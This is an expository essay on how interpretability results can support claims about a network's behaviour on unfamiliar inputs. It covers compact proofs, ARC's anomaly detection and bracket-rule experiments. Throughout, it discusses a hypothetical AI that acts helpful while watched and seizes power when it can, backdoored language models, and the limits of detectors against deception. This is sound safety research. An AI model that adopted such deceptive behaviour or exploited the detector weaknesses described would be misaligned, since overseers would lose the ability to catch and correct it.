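Even on familiar inputs, a high share of loss recovered may not show much understanding of the network. *Dmitry's Koan*, an online essay about precision in interpretability, gives the example of n-gram models, which predict the next word from counts of how often short sequences of words occur and can run on a personal computer. Sequences of up to three or four words are enough to account for almost all of the difference in loss between a transformer with random weights and a large, modern Llama model. But n-gram models don't explain how Llama works, and their loss is worse than that of GPT-1, OpenAI's first transformer language model, or even a much smaller transformer.

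The essay attributes this to the loss being logarithmic. For each token, the loss is the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the token that actually came next. Suppose that a model with random weights gives 50,000 tokens equal probability, for a loss of 10.8. If an n-gram model has a loss of 4.0 and the full network has 2.5, the n-gram model achieves 6.8/8.3, or 82%, of the network's improvement over random weights. The n-gram model's uncertainty is equivalent to choosing among about 55 equally likely tokens, and the network's to choosing among about 12. Almost everything that people value in a language model, such as following an argument or answering a question, has to come from the remaining 18%.

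The choice of baseline can also make an explanation look better than it is. In *Rigorously Testing Interpretability Hypotheses Using Causal Scrubbing*, Chan, Garriga-Alonso and colleagues developed a stricter test than ordinary ablation. Researchers first state what information each part of a network carries. They then replace each part's activity with its activity on another input that should carry the same information, and check whether the behaviour persists. When the researchers tested a network that classifies strings of brackets, their best explanation recovered 72% of the loss. The remaining loss was 1.22, whereas giving every string the same 26% chance of being balanced would have produced a loss of only 0.57. The 72% looked respectable because the baseline came from shuffling the correct labels, which heavily penalises a network that makes confident predictions. The researchers still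 thought the result was meaningful because they expected the explanation to beat the constant guess easily after a correction for overconfidence.

An alternative measure is the computation needed to train a network that performs only as well as the explanation. In the earlier example, where the full model's loss was 3.0 and the circuit's was 3.3, the circuit recovered 96% of the improvement. If each doubling of training computation lowers the loss by 0.1, the circuit performs like a network trained with an eighth of the computation, which sounds much less impressive. A participant in a discussion on *Lucius Bushnaq's Shortform* favoured this measure and complained that loss recovered with a baseline of zeros "gives misleadingly big numbers". Another pointed out that it is hard to find the right curve for converting loss to computation.

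Researchers can also compare the explanation's outputs with the network's directly. eca, in *All of eca's Comments + Replies*, proposed this because two different outputs can have the same loss. A user called LawrenceC replied with a network that computes

$$f(x) = \sin(x) + \sin(x) - \sin(x)$$

Two of the three terms in the network cancel each other, so an explanation that includes only the third gives exactly the right output. But nothing guarantees that the two will still cancel on an unfamiliar input. Causal scrubbing looks inside the network, but it is also a test on a chosen set of inputs, because the appendix *Causal scrubbing* defines the behaviour to be explained as an average over a distribution.

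However, sceptics cannot reasonably demand a complete explanation. *Dmitry's Koan* describes the demand to explain every trace of noise from training as the opposite mistake to accepting the n-gram model. A network may use spare parameters to memorise single training examples, or a passage of obscure fan fiction that a few dozen websites quote. Each memory lowers the loss slightly, but a useful explanation may have to omit it. Every practical explanation will therefore leave a remainder, and the size of that remainder, measured in average loss, is a poor guide to its importance.

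### Replies to the thought experiment

One commenter on Kovařík's post replied that nobody should expect loss recovered to reveal directly whether a superintelligence is dangerous. The commenter argued that interpretability researchers hope to understand the internals, so the circuit they find in X should include a part that represents whether the superintelligence can take over the world. That describes the goal fairly, but researchers who choose components by how much they affect loss on familiar inputs may never examine that part. They would need to work out what it computes, or test it on inputs that change its output.

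The same commenter mentioned mechanistic anomaly detection, which does not require anyone to understand the model's internals. The Alignment Research Center's *Mechanistic anomaly detection and ELK* illustrates the idea with a model that predicts whether a diamond will appear to remain in a vault. Researchers first find an explanation of how the model's structure produces its normal predictions. When the model later predicts that the diamond will appear to remain, they check whether the same explanation accounts for that prediction. If it does not, something else may be responsible, such as a thief having tampered with the camera. Applied to X, the method would flag an action that came from computation not covered by the explanation "X is behaving as A".

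An incomplete explanation then only has to make it possible to recognise when the network has stopped working in the familiar way, not to predict what it will do on unfamiliar inputs. That would be enough for a developer who can block the network's action in time. But the method needs a formal notion of explanation and a way to tell whether an explanation applies to a single input, without too many false alarms. Experiments with language models have found detectors that work well on some tasks, but none that works across all models and tasks.

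Another reply defended the measure itself. Nobody knows a short algorithm for a rich task such as predicting text, so explaining a high fraction of the loss in terms that people can understand would be impressive. Even if the explanation were incomplete, researchers would have had to learn a great deal about the network. The reply made an exception for tasks where people already know an algorithm that performs well. On those tasks, an explanation can score highly without matching anything inside the network, so researchers need a test such as causal scrubbing to check whether it matches.

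One commenter considered an explanation of 99.9% of the loss that had passed such a test, and argued that researchers with this explanation would probably understand almost everything interesting that training had put into the network. In typical stories about deceptive AI, the system reasons about its deception on a fairly large fraction of inputs, so researchers would probably have to understand that reasoning to explain so much of the loss. The commenter conceded that people might still die because the missing 0.1% was the part that mattered, or because something other than ordinary training had shaped the network, such as someone planting a hidden behaviour or the network steering its own training.

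A figure of 99.9% is a much stricter standard than the n-gram model's 82%, but it still allows large errors on a few tokens. In the example above, 0.1% of the improvement is 0.0083 per token. The explanation could therefore fall short by 5 on one token in every 600, giving the right token less than a hundredth of the probability that the network gives it. Missing a behaviour that appears once in a million tokens would barely affect the score.

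Whether the system's ordinary outputs depend on its reasoning about deception also matters more than how often it reasons that way. Suppose X answers a question about cooking by working out that a takeover is impossible, that people are watching and that a helpful answer would keep their trust. The reply is strong against this design, because the deceptive reasoning produces the helpful answer and an accurate account of how X answers must include it. But X might instead have ordinary machinery for answering questions, plus a separate check that intervenes only when a takeover is possible. The reply is weak in that case, because the check could run on every input and still contribute nothing to the loss on familiar inputs.

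People can deliberately build systems that resemble the second design. A backdoor is a hidden behaviour that appears only when the input contains a secret trigger. *Can we find whether models have been backdoored* trained language models with simple backdoors. The methods used often damaged the models so badly that nobody would have deployed them, and the models also became much easier to manipulate with ordinary jailbreaks (prompts that get round a model's safety training). This gives some support to the hope that a hidden exception will leave traces. But recovering the trigger was hard even in these simple cases, and knowing which direction in the model's internal activity corresponded to the attacker's goal did not help to find the trigger.

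Kovařík first claimed that the percentage of loss explained is not a good interpretability metric. After the replies, he revised this to say that it is not enough to get guarantees. He also suggested that it is a good way to track intellectual progress in the field, as long as nobody takes 100% to mean that they understand what is happening inside the system.

### Guarantees and ordinary evidence

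The revised claim is correct. A score of 100% cannot guarantee safety, because X is logically possible, scores 100% and is dangerous. However, a similar argument applies to almost everything we learn from experience. A bridge that has carried traffic for fifty years could collapse under the next lorry, but we still treat those fifty years as evidence that it is safe.

Despite the sceptical argument, success on familiar inputs can still be evidence about behaviour on unfamiliar ones. Suppose that before testing a network, we think there is a 50% chance that it makes visible errors on familiar inputs, a 45% chance that it follows the intended rule everywhere, and a 5% chance that it follows the rule on familiar inputs but has a harmful exception elsewhere. It then passes every test on familiar inputs, which rules out the first possibility and raises the other two to 90% and 10%. Our confidence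 that it follows the rule on unfamiliar inputs has doubled, although we have not tested any of them.

Tests on familiar inputs cannot raise our confidence in the favoured hypothesis above 90%. The two remaining hypotheses predict the same results on those inputs, so the odds between them stay at 9 to 1 however many such tests we run. To get beyond 90%, we need either a reason to have started with better odds or evidence about which the two hypotheses make different predictions.

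Simplicity can provide the first of these, because exceptions make a rule longer. This argument works well against arbitrary exceptions, such as a network that adds correctly except when the first number is 71, but less well against X, which may not have a special exception. X could follow the single rule "do whatever best serves my goal". Under that rule, it would be helpful while people can still stop it and take over when they no longer can. The apparent exception follows from the rule, so it takes no extra bits to describe.

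Finding a mechanism can provide evidence against a hidden exception, because a network with one must differ internally from a network without one. If the probability of an exception is initially 10%, and a search would detect it 80% of the time and never raise a false alarm, then finding nothing lowers that probability to about 2%. But if the search consists only of ablating components and measuring the loss on familiar inputs, it has almost no chance of detecting an exception that never affects that loss, and the probability stays at about 10%. A discovered circuit is therefore evidence against an exception only to the extent that the work that found the circuit could also have found the exception.

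The worst case in the probability-ratio bound occurs only if the new distribution concentrates on exactly the inputs where the explanation fails. If the change in distribution is unrelated to those failures, the rate of disagreement will stay near e, however large w is. The worst case becomes plausible when an attacker searches for failures, or when a system like X waits for situations that nobody could safely test. Neither concern applies to a small network trained on modular addition, so a sceptic would need to give some other reason to expect trouble.

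## The conditional view: know the rule and bound the rest

People who hold the conditional view accept that computation outside a circuit can change the answer on unfamiliar inputs, so they ask for a limit on its effect. Suppose that, on every input in some set, the circuit alone gives its answer a lead of at least 3 logits over every other answer, and the rest of the network's computation never shifts that lead by more than 2. The network must then give the circuit's answer on every input in the set, including kinds of input that never occurred in training. An average faithfulness score can't establish this, because it doesn't set a maximum for the shift.

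Researchers have tried to meet this demand by proving a limit on the remainder's effect, estimating that effect, checking for it on each new input, and testing an explanation's predictions on unfamiliar inputs.

### From an explanation to a guarantee

Gross, Agrawal and colleagues (2024), in *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability*, turned explanations into verifiers, which are programs that read a network's parameters and return a number. They first specified a set of inputs, how often each occurs and the correct answer to each. They then wrote a verifier that used the explanation to avoid running the network on every input, and proved that, for any parameters, the number returned is never higher than the network's true accuracy on the specified inputs. If the verifier returns 0.95 for a particular network, that network has an accuracy of at least 95% on those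 inputs.

A mistaken explanation leads to a low accuracy bound but cannot make the bound false, because the proof holds for all possible parameters. A verifier that always returns 0 is valid but useless, and one that runs the network on every input gives the exact accuracy but needs too much computation for all but tiny tasks. Useful verifiers lie in between. They sort the inputs into groups and, for each group, set whatever the explanation leaves out to the most harmful values it could take. Gross and colleagues call this pessimal ablation. Ordinary ablation would use zeros or averages instead.

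The researchers tried the method on transformers that output the largest of four whole numbers from 0 to 63. There are about 16.8 million possible inputs, few enough to check them all and compare each guarantee with the network's actual accuracy. They trained 151 networks from different random starting points, each with a single attention head and no MLPs. The networks' average accuracy was 99.92%.

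The mechanism is simple. The head puts more weight on larger numbers and copies the numbers it weights. Each number gets about 3.4 times the weight of a number 1 smaller, so in a sequence of one 40 and three 39s, the 40 gets about 53% of the weight. With three 37s instead, it gets about 93%. The order of the numbers makes almost no difference.

One strategy uses the fact that an attention head computes a weighted average. A sequence might contain the largest number, the last number and two others. If the network is right when either of those two replaces the other, and also when neither is present, it is right on the original sequence too. Checking sequences with at most three distinct numbers is therefore enough to cover the rest, which greatly reduces the work. A hundred shorter strategies don't check even these sequences. They examine separately where the head puts its weight, what it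 copies, and what the last number contributes directly to the output, and then assume that the worst cases coincide. Together with the first strategy and the exhaustive check, they make 102 strategies, a few of which appear below.

| Strategy | Operations (approximate) | Guaranteed accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Run every sequence | 2⁴⁷ | 99.9% |
| Check sequences with up to three distinct numbers | 2²⁵ | 95.3% |
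| Examine the parts separately, with an averaging trick | 2²¹ | 70.2% |
| Examine the parts separately, without the trick | 2²¹ | 34.9% |
| Also use cheap approximations for attention and the direct contribution | 2²¹ | 28.3% |

The averaging trick shows how understanding a network can improve a guarantee with almost no extra computation. Suppose the right answer's lead is the sum of two parts. When y = 1 the parts are 10 and 0, and when y = 2 they are 0 and 10. The lead is always 10, but taking the minimum of each part separately gives only 0 + 0 = 0. If we know that the second part depends almost entirely on y, we can add its average for each y to the first part before taking the minimum, and get a lower bound close to 10. In the experiment, using this kind of knowledge doubled the guarantee.

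Gross and colleagues also counted the free parameters still needed to describe the network's behaviour if the explanation were correct. The count fell from about a billion for the exhaustive check to about 16,000 for the 95.3% proof, and to between 4,000 and 8,000 for the shorter ones, so shorter proofs relied on more understanding of the network. The guarantee also depended on how faithful the explanation was. Some proofs treat the head's attention scores as a single pattern that depends only on the size of the number. For proofs of the same length, the guarantee tended to be better in networks where that pattern was more dominant. An explanation that omits something important loses part of its guarantee, even if the omission would barely affect an average score.

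### Why small errors compound

The networks were right 99.9% of the time, so a guarantee of 28% reflects weakness in the proof, which comes from small errors with no known pattern. Suppose an explanation leaves 10,000 errors of size 0.01, each positive or negative. If the signs are unrelated, the errors mostly cancel and their sum is typically about 1. But a proof has to allow for all of them having the same sign, which gives a sum of 100. Ruling that out requires proving that the errors have no structure that would align them, and proving a lack of structure is often very hard in mathematics.

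The gap widens as errors pass through successive steps. If a step can at worst triple an error but normally leaves its size unchanged, then after ten steps the worst-case error is 3¹⁰, or about 59,000, times the usual one. Gross and colleagues met this problem within a single attention head, whose table of attention scores is a product of several matrices. Approximating the whole table by one pattern causes little error, but computing the table takes time. When they approximated each matrix separately and allowed for the worst combination of errors, their limit on the total error was orders of magnitude too high and the guarantee became worthless. Similarly, the last number's direct contribution to the output has almost no effect on performance, yet using a crude limit on its error reduced the guaranteed accuracy to 0.0003%.

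The method carried over to 604 further networks trained on sequences of other lengths, all still one-layer networks without MLPs. Gross and colleagues leave to future work larger models and networks with MLPs or normalisation layers. Very preliminary tests on networks that do modular addition suggested that worst-case reasoning is only part of the problem. When the researchers replaced the supposedly patternless errors with random noise, guarantees based on the shorter arguments still dropped steeply. Some of what looked like noise was probably computation that nobody had understood yet.

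### The inputs that a proof covers

A proof covers exactly the inputs that the researchers specify, whether or not they occurred in training. Suppose that developers want a network to follow Nested, the rule for properly nested brackets, and that researchers specify all 1,048,576 strings of 20 brackets. These include the strings that have equal numbers of opening and closing brackets but are not properly nested, which the training data left out. A network that follows Equal-Count is wrong on all 167,960 of those strings, so its accuracy is 84%. Proving an accuracy above 84% would rule out Equal-Count. Because the researchers also specify the correct answers, such a proof addresses both whether the network's behaviour is predictable and whether it gives the answers the developers want.

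The guarantee is still an average. The 95.3% proof leaves room for errors on nearly 800,000 sequences and does not limit how those errors cluster. The mechanism shows where they might cluster, because the head in these networks reliably copies only numbers above about 7. About one in 8,000 sequences contains only smaller numbers, so failing on all of them would hardly lower the average. A user who plans to supply only small numbers therefore needs a new proof for that set. A certificate that a circuit stays the same when the data used to find it change slightly gives a different, narrower assurance.

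A sceptic can accept all of this and still object that it doesn't help with the system that pretends to be an assistant. To prove that system safe, researchers would have to specify the situations in which it could seize power and the acceptable behaviour in each. They can specify the possible inputs and acceptable outputs for sums, brackets and board games, but nobody has a formal description of everything a language model may encounter or of what counts as a good response.

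### Explanations that fall short of proof

The Alignment Research Center (ARC), which funded the work on compact proofs, does not expect proofs to work for large networks. It looks instead for heuristic explanations, which treat the parts of a network as unrelated until someone points out a relation between them. Mathematicians reason this way about the digits of π. Nobody has proved that a tenth of them are zeros in the long run, but a tenth is the best estimate because no known pattern favours any digit. The estimate can be revised if someone finds one. For the 10,000 small errors above, this reasoning gives a typical total of 1 instead of a worst case of 100. For one of the networks that find the largest of four numbers, ARC roughly followed the 95.3% proof but estimated the errors instead of bounding them. The resulting heuristic estimate was much closer to the true accuracy.

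Heuristic explanations need some standard of quality, because anyone can invent a loose story about a network. ARC's proposal is surprise accounting:

$$\text{total surprise} = \text{surprise of the explanation} + \text{surprise given the explanation}$$

Both terms are measured in bits. The first counts how many things about the network had to turn out a certain way for the explanation to apply. The second measures how improbable the behaviour still is to someone who knows the explanation.

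ARC illustrates this with a circuit of logic gates that takes eight true-or-false inputs. Each half of the circuit passes all eight inputs through AND and OR gates, with NOT gates on some wires, and a final gate combines the two results. The wiring looks random, but the output is TRUE for all 256 possible input combinations.

| Explanation so far | Bits for the explanation | Bits remaining | Total |
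|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 256 | 256 |
| The final gate is an OR | 1 | 106.25 | 107.25 |
| The NOT gates in the two halves match in a regular way | 16 | 91.17 | 107.17 |
| Every AND in one half corresponds to an OR in the other | 23 | 0 | 23 |

With no explanation, each output is like a coin toss, so 256 identical outputs amount to 256 bits of surprise. An OR gate gives TRUE for three-quarters of random inputs, so once we know the gate is an OR, each TRUE carries only log₂(4/3), or about 0.415 bits. Noticing the OR adds one bit of surprise, because the gate could equally have been an AND.

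The pattern of NOT gates takes 15 more bits to describe. It implies that the results of the two halves tend to differ, with a correlation of −0.125. If each half is TRUE half the time and their correlation is ρ, the OR of the two is TRUE with probability (3 − ρ)/4, which here is 0.78125. This reduces the surprise by barely more than those 15 bits. But seven more bits, describing how ANDs match with ORs, show that one half is the exact negation of the other. The OR of a statement and its negation is always TRUE, so no surprise remains.

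Surprise accounting resembles the two-part code from the minimum description length method, but it keeps the given circuit fixed and measures how well an explanation accounts for that circuit's behaviour. With the two-part code, the shortest hypothesis for data consisting of 256 TRUEs is "always output TRUE", which describes the behaviour perfectly without mentioning a single gate. Under surprise accounting, "X is behaving as A", the description that explained 100% of the loss in Kovařík's thought experiment, would earn little credit because it derives nothing from X's parameters.

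A good explanation of this kind can also extend to untested inputs. Suppose researchers had tried only some of the 256 inputs and always got TRUE. The 23-bit explanation might well still be the best account of those results, and it implies TRUE on all the other inputs.

The number of bits depends on the choice of reference class. The OR gate counts as one bit only because ARC considered circuits made of ANDs and ORs in equal proportion, and a different starting assumption would change the count. The choice of description language raises the same difficulty. A sceptic can add that a component which never affects familiar outputs leaves no surprise to account for, so an explanation of those outputs alone can omit it without adding bits. In its more recent plans, ARC therefore aims to explain the structure of the whole network rather than a chosen list of behaviours.

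### Beating random sampling

ARC's *Competing with sampling* (2025) sets a more concrete target, which ARC calls the matching sampling principle. A method that uses a network's structure should estimate its average output at least as accurately as running the network on random inputs does, given the same amount of computation.

This would be valuable for estimating the probability of rare failures. Suppose a catastrophic output requires three independent conditions, each with a probability of one in a million. The probability of catastrophe is then 10⁻¹⁸, so researchers who only sampled outputs would need around 10¹⁸ runs to measure it. If they knew the three conditions and knew they were independent, they could estimate each probability separately and multiply the results, using about three million runs in total.

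ARC also requires the estimate to be deductive. Suppose a network's known structure suggests an average output of 0, but the network outputs 1 on each of 100 inputs chosen from 2ⁿ possible ones. Random sampling would give an estimate of 1. ARC's method should give 100/2ⁿ, because the 100 results are no reason to expect a 1 on any other input unless an explanation connects them. This requirement rules out the unsupported step from tested to untested inputs that sceptics object to.

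Wu, Lecomte and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating the expected output of wide random MLPs more efficiently than sampling*, met the target for networks made up only of MLP layers with random parameters. Their method starts from the known distribution of the inputs and calculates summary statistics for each layer from those of the layer before, without running any input through the network. These statistics, called cumulants, include means, covariances and measures of how far a distribution departs from a bell curve. For example, many networks use a step that replaces negative numbers with zero. If the numbers entering that step follow a bell curve with mean 0 and standard deviation 2, their average afterwards can be calculated without sampling as 2/√(2π), or about 0.8.

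For networks with n units in each layer, sampling takes time proportional to n²/ε² to reach a typical error of ε. Wu and colleagues prove that their best method takes time proportional to n/ε² if the number of layers is fixed, ε is small enough and the non-linear steps are polynomials. They also tested the method with the more usual non-linear step described above, on networks with four hidden layers of 256 units. It outperformed sampling across amounts of computation spanning seven orders of magnitude, sometimes by a factor of more than 100. Its advantage was larger for rarer events.

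These networks differ greatly from the ones people worry about. They were untrained, so they contained no learned mechanism to explain, and the researchers knew the exact distribution of the inputs. By late 2025, ARC had made substantial but incomplete progress on two-layer networks in which only the second layer was trained. In a 2026 overview of ARC's research, one of its researchers acknowledges that the organisation does not yet fully understand a single non-trivial case of finding structure in a network and using it in an estimate.

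The sceptic objects to the default assumption that unexplained parts are unrelated. The assumption is reasonable for random parameters, but training selects parameters for their combined effect, and in the worst case it could produce a network whose parts work together to mislead people. ARC agrees that perhaps no practical analysis could find the structure in a finished network. It plans to build the explanation during training, recording structure as training adds it. The explanation could be as large as the network and just as incomprehensible to people, so an algorithm would use it instead. If the plan works, it will justify confidence without anyone finding a simple mechanism.

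Paul Christiano, who returned to lead ARC in 2026, writes in *Returning to ARC* that if ARC can explain why a model's predictions are good on its training data, people could use that explanation to predict when a change of distribution would make the predictions worse. For example, the model might be truthful only when its internal computation indicates that it is in training. He thinks such explanations very likely exist, but sees less than a 50% chance of finding them with reasonable resources. He gives ARC about a 10% chance of reaching its most ambitious goals before AI systems make its researchers' work obsolete.

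### Flagging outputs that arise for a different reason

Unlike proofs and estimates, mechanistic anomaly detection does not require researchers to describe the relevant inputs in advance. It is ARC's method of checking whether the usual explanation accounts for each new output. Let f(x) be a number that summarises the output, such as how strongly a model predicts that the diamond will appear to remain in its vault, and let E[f] be its average over trusted training data. For a new input x*, researchers try to determine how much of the difference f(x*) − E[f] comes from the mechanisms that explain the variation in the training data. The method is meant to identify strange processing, which can occur even on inputs that an ordinary anomaly detector would consider normal.

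The method relies on a property that was a weakness in the search for circuits. Suppose that a model's computation includes a choice c(x) between giving its honest prediction h(x) and giving a deceptive answer s(x):

$$f(x) = \begin{cases} h(x) & \text{if } c(x) = \text{tell the truth} \\ s(x) & \text{if } c(x) = \text{deceive} \end{cases}$$

On the training data, the model always chooses to tell the truth, so an explanation can replace that choice with the constant "tell the truth" and still account for every training output. Such an explanation can't predict deception, but developers can use it to detect deception. When the model deceives, it outputs s(x*), while the explanation gives h(x*). The mismatch shows that something outside the explanation affected the output, so the developers can block the output even if they never knew that the model contained such a choice.

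In effect, the detector checks the remainder on one input at a time, which is much easier than limiting its effect on all possible inputs. ARC suggests practising on backdoors. A defender would commit to a detection method, then an attacker would plant a hidden behaviour in a model, and the defender would have to recognise the inputs that trigger it. ARC expects recognising these inputs to be far easier than finding a backdoor before anyone has used it.

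False alarms are an unsolved problem. If an explanation disagrees with the network on 1% of familiar inputs, a detector that flags every disagreement will raise about 10,000 alarms per million inputs. If one input in a million leads to a betrayal, almost every alarm will be false. Unfamiliar inputs make this worse, because harmless novelty can also change how the network produces an output. For example, when a thief uses an unusual drill, a security system may keep the diamond safe by a process that never occurred in training.

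A sceptic can also question whether X's betrayal would have a different cause from its help. If X always does whatever best serves its goal, both have the same cause. A broad description of X's normal reason for acting would cover the betrayal, and a narrow one would flag many harmless actions. Supporters hope that a suitable description exists between these extremes, but they have no general method for finding it. According to the 2026 overview, nobody has turned the idea into a well-defined mathematical conjecture or provided serious evidence for it, and ARC has mostly set it aside while it works on explaining why models perform well.

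Even a perfect detector would need someone to act on its alarms. Developers can normally stop the system and retrain it on the input that caused the problem. ARC notes that this may not be enough if a shutdown would cause a disaster, or if nobody can tell what the output should have been.

### Judging an explanation by its predictions

Some researchers propose a simpler test: using the explanation to predict what the network will do on unfamiliar inputs, then checking the prediction. Biderman, Khan and colleagues argue in *Don't Just "Fix it in Post"* (2026) that an explanation of a real mechanism should predict behaviour under controlled changes of distribution. The new inputs should leave the proposed mechanism intact but break any shortcut that would have given the same answers on familiar inputs. They cite work on BERT, an early language model from Google, in which individual neurons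 appeared to represent simple concepts partly because the datasets used to inspect them were narrow.

*Rigorous Interpretation Is a Form of Evaluation* (Lee, Liu and colleagues, 2026) gives an example of two explanations that can be told apart only on unfamiliar inputs. A model translates English sentences about people into Spanish and must choose a gender for "the doctor". In its training data, every doctor is male and every male person is a doctor. Researchers find a neuron that causes the model to choose the masculine form. The neuron may respond to doctors, which would mean the model infers gender from profession, or it may respond to men, in which case it is no evidence of bias. On familiar inputs, both explanations are equally faithful and simple, and ablating the neuron has the same effect under either.

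A sentence about a female doctor distinguishes between the two explanations. Suppose they start out equally likely, and the neuron has a 95% chance of being active on such a sentence under the first explanation and a 5% chance under the second. If it is active, the odds become 19 to 1 in favour of the first.

Lee and colleagues want explanations to be falsifiable and reproducible as well as predictive. They assess four families of methods, including sparse autoencoders and the study of attention patterns, and find that none currently meets all three standards. In one of their examples, researchers had used chat-format text to identify a feature connected with refusing requests, but the feature did not carry over when the same model processed ordinary web text.

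There is some evidence that prediction can work. Li and colleagues trained hundreds of small transformers on tasks like the bracket one. They were able to predict which rule each network would follow on unfamiliar inputs using only its attention patterns on familiar ones, including patterns related to bracket depth. But when they ablated the components responsible for these patterns, they found that a pattern could suppress the rule it predicted. A pattern could therefore be a reliable sign of a rule without causing it.

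Biderman and colleagues agree with the sceptic that successful prediction does not require a correct account of the mechanism. They consider prediction necessary for understanding but not sufficient, since someone could fit a curve to past results and predict well without knowing what produced them. If 95 out of 100 networks with a certain attention pattern follow Nested, the pattern is good evidence about the next network from the same training procedure. The correlation may not hold for a network trained in another way, and only someone who knew what causes the behaviour could tell whether it does.

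Researchers can also only test predictions on unfamiliar inputs they can construct. This is easy for the translation model, because they know which two explanations they need to tell apart and can write a sentence about a female doctor. For X, they would need a situation where a takeover appears possible, realistic enough that X's computation could not distinguish it from a real opportunity.

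## Is the simple rule the intended one?

Brackets suit this question because anyone can state the correct rule and write any number of unfamiliar strings. Researchers at OpenAI analysed a network that closes lists in Python code. A group based mainly at Harvard trained hundreds of networks on strings of brackets that two different rules fit equally well. Both groups found networks that did very well on the inputs used to study them by following a simple rule other than the intended one.

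### A circuit that measures depth by averaging

In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, Gao, Rajaram and colleagues (2025) tried to train networks whose circuits people could read. In an ordinary, dense transformer, almost every parameter is non-zero and each neuron connects to thousands of others. After every training step, the OpenAI researchers kept only the largest values in each block of parameters and set the rest to zero. In their sparsest networks, about one parameter in a thousand was non-zero.

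They trained the networks on Python code and wrote 20 small tasks, each a choice between two ways of continuing a piece of code. For each task, they looked for the smallest set of nodes, or circuit, that could still do it while every other node was frozen at its average over the training data. A node here is a single neuron or a single number that a layer reads or writes, which is much smaller than an attention head. At the same level of performance, the circuits in a sparse network were about 16 times smaller than those in a dense network with the same loss on the training data.

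In one task, the network has to close a list. A flat list, such as a list of numbers, ends with one closing bracket, and the last row of a nested list, or list of lists, ends with two. The circuit for this task has only seven nodes and four edges and works in three steps.

The network first turns each token into a list of numbers, called an embedding. For an opening bracket, three of these numbers act as bracket detectors.

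The second step is averaging. An attention head adds up the three detectors to get a single signal for each token. This head gives every position almost the same weight, so its output is proportional to

$$\frac{\text{opening brackets so far}}{\text{tokens so far}}$$

The network uses the size of this number as its measure of how deeply the list is nested.

The third step is thresholding, which turns the average into a choice between one bracket and two. A head in a later layer divides its weight between the text and an attention sink, a fixed alternative that adds nothing to the output. In simplified form, if the text has a score of s and the sink has a score of s₀, the text's share of the weight is

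$$\frac{1}{1 + e^{-(s - s_0)}}$$

This share changes sharply around s = s₀. It is 99.3% when the text's score is 5 higher than the sink's and 0.7% when it is 5 lower. The average from the previous step sets the text's score. When that score is high enough, the head switches on and the network predicts two closing brackets.

The correct measure of depth is the number of opening brackets minus the number of closing brackets. The length of the text should not affect it, but in this circuit it does. The following cases assume an invented threshold of 0.15.

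| Text | Opening brackets | Tokens | Average | Circuit's reading | Correct reading |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Short nested list | 2 | 10 | 0.20 | nested | nested |
| Longer nested list | 2 | 20 | 0.10 | flat | nested |
| Short flat list | 1 | 10 | 0.10 | flat | flat |
| Flat list after a comment with a stray bracket | 2 | 12 | 0.17 | nested | flat |

If flat lists always had one opening bracket and nested lists always had two, this threshold would give the right answer for lists of 7 to 13 tokens. Moving the threshold would shift the range, but the longest list in it would always be less than twice as long as the shortest, because a flat list of n tokens needs 1/n to be below the threshold and a nested one needs 2/n to be above it. Real nested lists often have more than two opening brackets, so the rule works better in practice than in this example.

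Gao and colleagues used the circuit to predict both kinds of failure, then tested the predictions on the unablated network. When they made a nested list very long, the network closed it with one bracket instead of two, and the size of the averaged signal tracked the error closely. When they put an unmatched opening bracket in a comment before a flat list, the network closed the list with two brackets. Long lists also caused errors in dense networks of similar ability, so the weakness did not come from forcing most of the parameters to be zero. This does not show that the dense networks contain the same circuit, since a different mechanism could also get worse as lists grow.

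The circuit therefore predicted the full network's errors on inputs outside the task. A user who trusted the network because its bracket circuit was so small would have made mistakes with long lists. They could have avoided these mistakes by working out what the circuit computes, which would have shown them that lists need to be short.

This success supports only limited conclusions. The training data contained billions of tokens of Python and may well have included long lists, and these inputs were unfamiliar mainly compared with the task's examples. The researchers studied only three of the 20 tasks by hand, chose them because they looked simple, and spent about a day on each. They reduced the bracket circuit to its final size by removing parts that seemed redundant and rescaling two signals to compensate. The circuit's channels also have 283 edges to the rest of the network, and the researchers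 doubt that anyone could trace the circuit without examples of the task. A replication, *Weight-Sparse Circuits May Be Interpretable Yet Unfaithful*, questions whether circuits pruned in this way match the network's own computation.

Sparse networks also need 100 to 1,000 times as much computation as dense ones of similar ability, and Gao and colleagues do not expect them ever to match the most capable models. OpenAI's *Understanding neural networks through sparse circuits* (2025) reports that large parts of even these small networks remain uninterpreted.

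### One training set, several rules

The list-closing circuit shows that training can produce a simple wrong rule, but not how often this happens or what causes it. Li and colleagues studied this using training data that fitted two rules. Equal-Count compares only the total numbers of opening and closing brackets, while Nested also checks their order.

The researchers trained 270 small transformers, each with about 53,000 to 153,000 parameters. The networks had one, two or three layers, two or four attention heads per layer, and a weight decay of 0, 0.001 or 0.01. For each of these 18 combinations, the researchers trained 15 networks, using five sets of initial parameters and three orderings of the data. All 270 networks correctly classified at least 99% of new strings of the kind used in training.

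The researchers then gave the networks 1,000 unfamiliar strings with equal totals but a bad order. Equal-Count accepts all of these and Nested rejects them all, so the share that a network rejects shows which rule it is closer to. Most networks fell into clusters. One cluster rejected almost nothing, as Equal-Count would, another rejected most of the strings, and a third, smaller cluster rejected about 55%.

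The match with Equal-Count was often exact, with 66 networks accepting every unfamiliar string. The match with Nested was usually approximate, as only 28 networks rejected at least 90% of the strings and only three of those rejected all of them. So even a network that researchers would reasonably describe as following Nested usually made some errors.

The number of layers and the use of weight decay had the most influence on the rule.

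| Layers | Without weight decay | With weight decay |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 18 of 30 in the third cluster, the rest Equal-Count | all 60 Equal-Count |
| 2 | mostly towards Nested, with a wide spread | more reliably towards Nested |
| 3 | very varied | still varied, but more often Equal-Count |

The number of heads made no significant difference. Networks with the same settings could differ by more than 90 percentage points on the unfamiliar strings because of random differences in their starting parameters or the order of their training data. Networks that settled on Nested often did so long after they had mastered the familiar strings, so stopping training when the familiar score levelled off could have resulted in a different rule.

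### Which rule is simpler?

Equal-Count is the shorter rule to write down. If training favoured the rule with the shorter description, and weight decay strengthened that preference, then weight decay should have pushed all the networks towards Equal-Count. It pushed networks with one or three layers towards that rule, but those with two layers away from it. Li and colleagues conclude that regularisation (any addition to training that discourages complicated solutions, such as weight decay) favours systematic rules over memorised examples, but that the simplest systematic rule differs between networks.

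This weakens one defence of Occam's razor, the suggestion that a network's architecture supplies the language for measuring simplicity. The architecture may well supply it, but adding a single layer changed which rule prevailed. A developer who wants Nested can't infer from the length of its written description whether training will produce it. But weight decay is an imperfect test of this idea, because it penalises large parameters rather than long descriptions.

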